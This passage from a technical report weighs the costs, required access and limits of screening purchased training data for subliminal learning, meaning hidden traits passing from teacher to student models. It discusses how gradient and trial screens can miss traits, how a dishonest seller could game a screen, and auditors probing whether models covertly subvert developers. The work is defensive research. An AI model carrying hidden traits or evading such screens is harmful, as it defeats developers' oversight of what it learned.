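| Random seed or data order in pretraining | Different numbers were effective, and preferences passed more weakly between Pythia versions | Not reliably |
| Pretraining checkpoint | The same lists had very different effects on different Pythia checkpoints | Not reliably |
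| Further chat training | Steering helped each OLMo-3 sibling predict the other's numbers | Possibly; the test did not include training on those numbers |
| Progress through the fine-tuning run | Masking by scores from the untrained model raised the elephant to 25–28%, compared with 80% at best-matched shares of 27% for scores from a trained copy | Only in part |
| Adapter rank or full fine-tuning | The cat rate was 87% with a rank-1 adapter and 3% under full fine-tuning | No |
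| Strength of penalties | Rank-256 students went from barely acquiring the preference to roughly the rank-8 level or above | No |
| Number of distinct lists | Full fine-tuning failed with 25,800 lists and succeeded with 500,000 | No |
| Optimiser | On 10,000 repeated lists, AdamW transferred the preference and SGD did not | Not when data are limited |
| System prompt | One student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under its training prompt and 0.9% under another | No |
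| New batch from the same teacher | The seed for generating lists mattered much more than the seed for training | Not reliably |
| Other data in the mixture | Clean examples raised misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% | No |

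## What model-specific screening costs and who can carry it out

Developers usually have to repeat a screen for every new student model, so the total work depends on how many models will be trained on the dataset. Screening for one small model takes little computing, but getting access to the model can be much harder than running the screen.

### The cost for one dataset

Take a student with 8 billion weights and a dataset of 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in all. For every token a model reads, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, in which the student only reads the data, therefore takes about

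$$2 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (5\times10^{6}) = 8\times10^{16}\ \text{operations}$$

Computing gradients adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it traces the error back through both the activations and the weights. Together, the two passes take 2.4×10¹⁷ operations. One epoch (one pass over the data) of full fine-tuning takes about the same, since training computes the same gradients and then uses them to update the weights.

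A trial copy trained on the whole dataset takes as much compute as the real run. The token scan that Madl tested compares a trial copy with 30 control students, so it needs 31 runs, or about 7.4×10¹⁸ operations per epoch. STIFLE needs ten runs for ten datasets of this size. Its matrix calculation adds almost no compute, because Egan and colleagues reduce it to a table with one row and one column per dataset. Training only LoRA adapters would cut the compute for each run by about a third, since the frozen weights need no gradients of their own.

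The times below assume one processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the last column assumes 20 base models of equal size.

| Screen | Operations, one base model | Time | Operations, 20 base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic classifier with 8 billion weights | 8×10¹⁶ | 13 minutes | 8×10¹⁶ |
| Forward pass through the student | 8×10¹⁶ | 13 minutes | 1.6×10¹⁸ |
| Gradients, or one trial copy for one epoch | 2.4×10¹⁷ | 40 minutes | 4.8×10¹⁸ |
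| STIFLE with ten datasets | 2.4×10¹⁸ | 7 hours | 4.8×10¹⁹ |
| One trial copy and 30 control students for one epoch | 7.4×10¹⁸ | 21 hours | 1.5×10²⁰ |

For a single student, a classifier this large saves no compute over a forward pass through the student itself. But the classifier only has to read the data once for all buyers. For 20 base models, computing gradients takes 60 times as much compute as the classifier, and trials with controls take about 1,900 times as much. However, the classifier cannot predict how the data will affect any particular student.

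Some preferences, like the peacock preference in Qwen, appear only after several epochs of training, so a short trial would miss them. Processor time grows in proportion to the number of epochs. Training the trial copy and its controls for ten epochs would occupy the same processor for almost nine days.

### Storing the gradients

Screens that score each example separately must also store a gradient for each one. A full gradient has one number for each of the 8 billion weights. At two bytes per number, that is 16 GB per example, or 160 TB for 10,000 examples. Researchers therefore use random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. With 4,096 numbers of four bytes each, an example takes up 16 KB and the whole dataset about 164 MB.

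Projection may be too imprecise for detecting subliminal learning. Projecting to $k$ numbers typically changes a cosine by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 numbers. In the digit networks, a rise of just 0.03 in coverage was enough to turn almost no transfer into strong transfer, so an error of 0.016 would make the two cases hard to tell apart. Averaging over examples does not remove the error, because all the examples share one projection.

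Coverage uses only the average gradient, so it does not need projection. A developer can add each full gradient to a running total and then discard it. The total takes 32 GB at four bytes per number. A developer needs projection to compare individual examples and remove the worst.

### Published costs

Most published figures come from data selection, where developers use gradients to choose the examples most useful for a task. In *LESS* (2024), Xia and colleagues report that computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100, a common data-centre processor, and storing them took 17.7 GB. Selecting the examples then took less than a minute. If they stored 8,192 two-byte numbers per example at each of four checkpoints, 17.7 GB corresponds to about 270,000 examples, and each gradient took about 0.16 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 gradients would take 27 minutes. This is reasonably close to the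 40 minutes in the table, given that the models, example lengths and training methods differ.

*LESSER* (2026) also supports the threefold difference in compute between a forward pass and a pass with gradients. Its method uses only the gradients of the output layer, which can be computed from a forward pass alone, and this reduced scoring operations by a factor of 3.0 in one application. Screening with the same shortcut could miss a trait such as sycophancy, which Madl located mainly in the inner layers.

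*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a wider range of estimates. Scoring data with LESS took 8.3×10¹⁸ operations. Scoring it by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the text and needs only a forward pass, took 1.5×10¹⁸. Comparing text embeddings took 4.4×10¹⁶, and the keyword method BM25 took 10⁸. A generic screen can therefore take much less compute than the 8-billion-weight classifier in the table.

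Screens that need little compute can also be combined with screens that need more. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 41,573 ordinary ones. They ran a generic classifier over the data, checked fewer than 200 candidates by hand, and then searched for other examples with gradients similar to those of the confirmed unsafe ones. The gradient search detected unsafe examples better than moderation classifiers did. However, it relied on the classifier to find the first few, and the classifier would find nothing in a set of number lists.

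### Costs that recur

Everything in the table except the classifier must be redone for a new base model. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) notes that gradients computed with Llama 2 or Qwen2 cannot be reused for Qwen3.5, because the models have different weights and training changes those weights differently. In that paper, the gradient stage of LESS took about 320 hours on four H100 processors, and about 460 hours for Qwen3.5-9B on the same data. These totals are much higher than in the original LESS work because computing time grows with the number of examples and checkpoints.

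Screening data for an update to the same model may take less computation. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) found that the ranking of examples by their gradients changed slowly between checkpoints. Recomputing gradients for part of the data recovered the same selection as recomputing all of them, and on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights it cut the time from 66 minutes to 18. But those rankings measured how useful examples were for tasks such as school mathematics, and the same shortcut may not work for hidden traits. Long and Paulo's elephant scores worked far better when they came from a copy that had already trained on random numbers for one pass.

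A new training recipe requires new trials and controls even if the base model stays the same. A developer can reuse controls when screening several datasets of the same kind from one teacher, for the same base model and recipe. Each additional dataset then needs only one more trial copy.

### Who holds what

The screens need different combinations of the student's weights, the teacher's weights or outputs, and clean data from the same teacher. Different parties often hold these.

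| Party | What it holds | Screens it can run | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data seller | The data, and usually access to the teacher | Content filters, comparison with clean data, trials on open models | The weights of buyers' closed models |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The data, and answers from trained copies | Content filters, trial copies tested with questions | The student's weights and activations, and often the recipe |
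| Provider of a closed model | The student's weights and the recipe | Gradient and activation screens, trial copies with full inspection | Clean data from an outside teacher; that teacher's weights |
| User of open weights | The same, for an open model | The same | The same |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the company grants | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

The seller is in the best position to supply clean data, by running the teacher again without the trait, and to have the teacher generate the several datasets that STIFLE needs. Unlike STIFLE, coverage requires the teacher's weights, which a seller cannot provide if it generated the data with another company's closed model.

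Customers of fine-tuning services have some reason to worry about hidden traits. According to Nief and colleagues, the original study reliably found subliminal learning when it trained GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class through OpenAI's service. They add that the service gives no details of its fine-tuning procedure, so they ran their own experiments on open models. Without those details, a customer cannot reproduce the planned run elsewhere.

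The customer can instead order a trial run through the service, which at least uses the right base model. If the resulting copy passes its tests, it makes sense to keep it, because a second run would cost as much again and the provider might have changed the procedure by then. The trial then becomes a check on the finished model. This check is limited because the customer can prompt the copy but cannot apply the weight lens, compare activations or calculate STIFLE's updates. The token scan would need probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

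A user of open weights can do all of this. For favoured words, Madl's open-source tool distill-lint runs the token scan and the output-layer edit using only the trained student and its base model. Madl warns that a clean result is no evidence against hidden rules that only a trigger activates.

If a customer fine-tunes a copy of a provider's closed model and uses it as the teacher to write training data, the provider can also calculate coverage, because it has the teacher's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The risk of transfer is high in this case because the teacher and student are likely to share a base model.

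### What outside auditors will be able to see

Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, but it is unclear whether those auditors will be able to screen training data. In September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls are working (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

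Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) that the companies would hire these auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of these three reports describes a right to examine a model's weights.

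Individual agreements are more specific. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, have begun to receive "employee-like access". At OpenAI, the terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives the nonprofit laboratory six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, and transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The published terms do not mention weights, gradients or fine-tuning. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

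Other assessors will get more access, according to OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, will receive selected training checkpoints, relevant training data, and the tools and computing it needs to run its own tests. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models.

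An assessor mainly needs checkpoints, training data and computing power to run a model-specific screen. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as "scoped", but the terms of that access don't make clear whether Apollo may compute gradients or fine-tune copies. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the whole pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The announced projects also have aims other than screening for hidden traits, such as finding out whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control. An auditor who wanted to test purchased data for hidden traits would probably have to negotiate for the access to do so.

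### What a certificate would have to name

No seller can certify that a dataset is safe for every buyer. The same number lists strongly affected one Qwen model but hardly affected others, and the outcome for a single model changed with the training recipe and the other data in the mixture. A universal certificate would also have to cover closed models that the seller cannot test and models that don't exist yet.

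A seller could honestly certify something much narrower, such as "We trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as released, on this file alone, with a rank-8 adapter, for three passes, under the default system prompt. Its answers to the attached questions did not differ detectably from those of 30 control students." The certificate would have to identify the exact checkpoint and file, preferably by a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters either. It would also have to include the learning rate, the optimiser, any penalties, and whether the student trained on hard or soft labels. If the buyer planned to add other data, the test would have to include that data too. The buyer would also need to know how often the test misses a trait.

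The recipe should include even details that seem trivial. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested rank-8 students under a system prompt that introduced the model as Claude instead of Qwen, the students named the wolf in 65.6% of their answers, compared with 20.8% under the Qwen prompt. How the teacher chooses its tokens also matters. Cat preferences passed most strongly when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while eagle preferences passed more strongly when its choices were more random. If a seller changes this setting, a certificate for an earlier batch is weak evidence about the next one.

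Twenty base models, three recipes and five mixtures would require 300 certificates, one for each combination. Testing each combination for one epoch would take 7.4×10¹⁸ operations, so testing them all would take about 2.2×10²¹, or around 260 days on the single processor assumed earlier. A large seller could spread this over many processors, but buyers would still need to reveal their recipes and mixtures to the seller, and some will refuse. Anthropic, for example, cites training information as something it cannot share publicly because it is commercially sensitive.

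A statement of origin would be easier to provide and useful to every buyer. It would name the model that wrote the data, its base model, and any prompts, fine-tuning and filters the seller used. A buyer could then see whether the teacher shares a base model with the planned student, and so whether a careful trial is worth the money, though the statement would not show that the data are safe. Madl likewise concludes that for hidden rules with a trigger, controlling where training data come from offers more protection than inspecting the finished model.

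### Screening by the provider

A buyer can benefit from a model-specific screen without having the student's weights, because a fine-tuning provider can run the screen for them. The provider already receives the buyer's data and computes gradients on it. It could average those gradients, or train a trial copy and inspect it, and return only the result. It could also offer this service to data sellers, who would upload a dataset and receive a certificate for one closed model and one training recipe.

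OpenAI's embedded assessments show that companies will let outsiders work in a similar way. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's protocols, which include a secure on-site environment. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI supplies the devices and pays for the computing, and Transluce can use some of its own tools and evaluations on the available models. An auditor could run or supervise data screening under the same conditions. The auditor would still face limits on what it could tell a buyer, since Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.

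Sellers might object to showing their data to a company that could become a competitor. A dishonest seller could also abuse the service by submitting altered versions of a dataset until one passed. The provider could limit the number of submissions and return a pass-or-fail verdict instead of detailed scores, but then an honest customer would learn less about what was wrong.

Access to the model also does not make a poor screen reliable. Madl had full access to the small Qwen model, but coverage still did no better than chance on masked words in that model. Before relying on a provider's verdicts, customers or auditors could submit datasets with a deliberately planted harmless trait, such as number lists from a copy of the provider's model that was given a preference for cats, along with clean lists from the unmodified model. They would first have to train the model on these datasets through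 the provider's service to confirm which ones pass on the trait. They could then use the provider's mistakes to estimate how often its screen misses a trait and how often it raises a false alarm, at least for traits of that kind.
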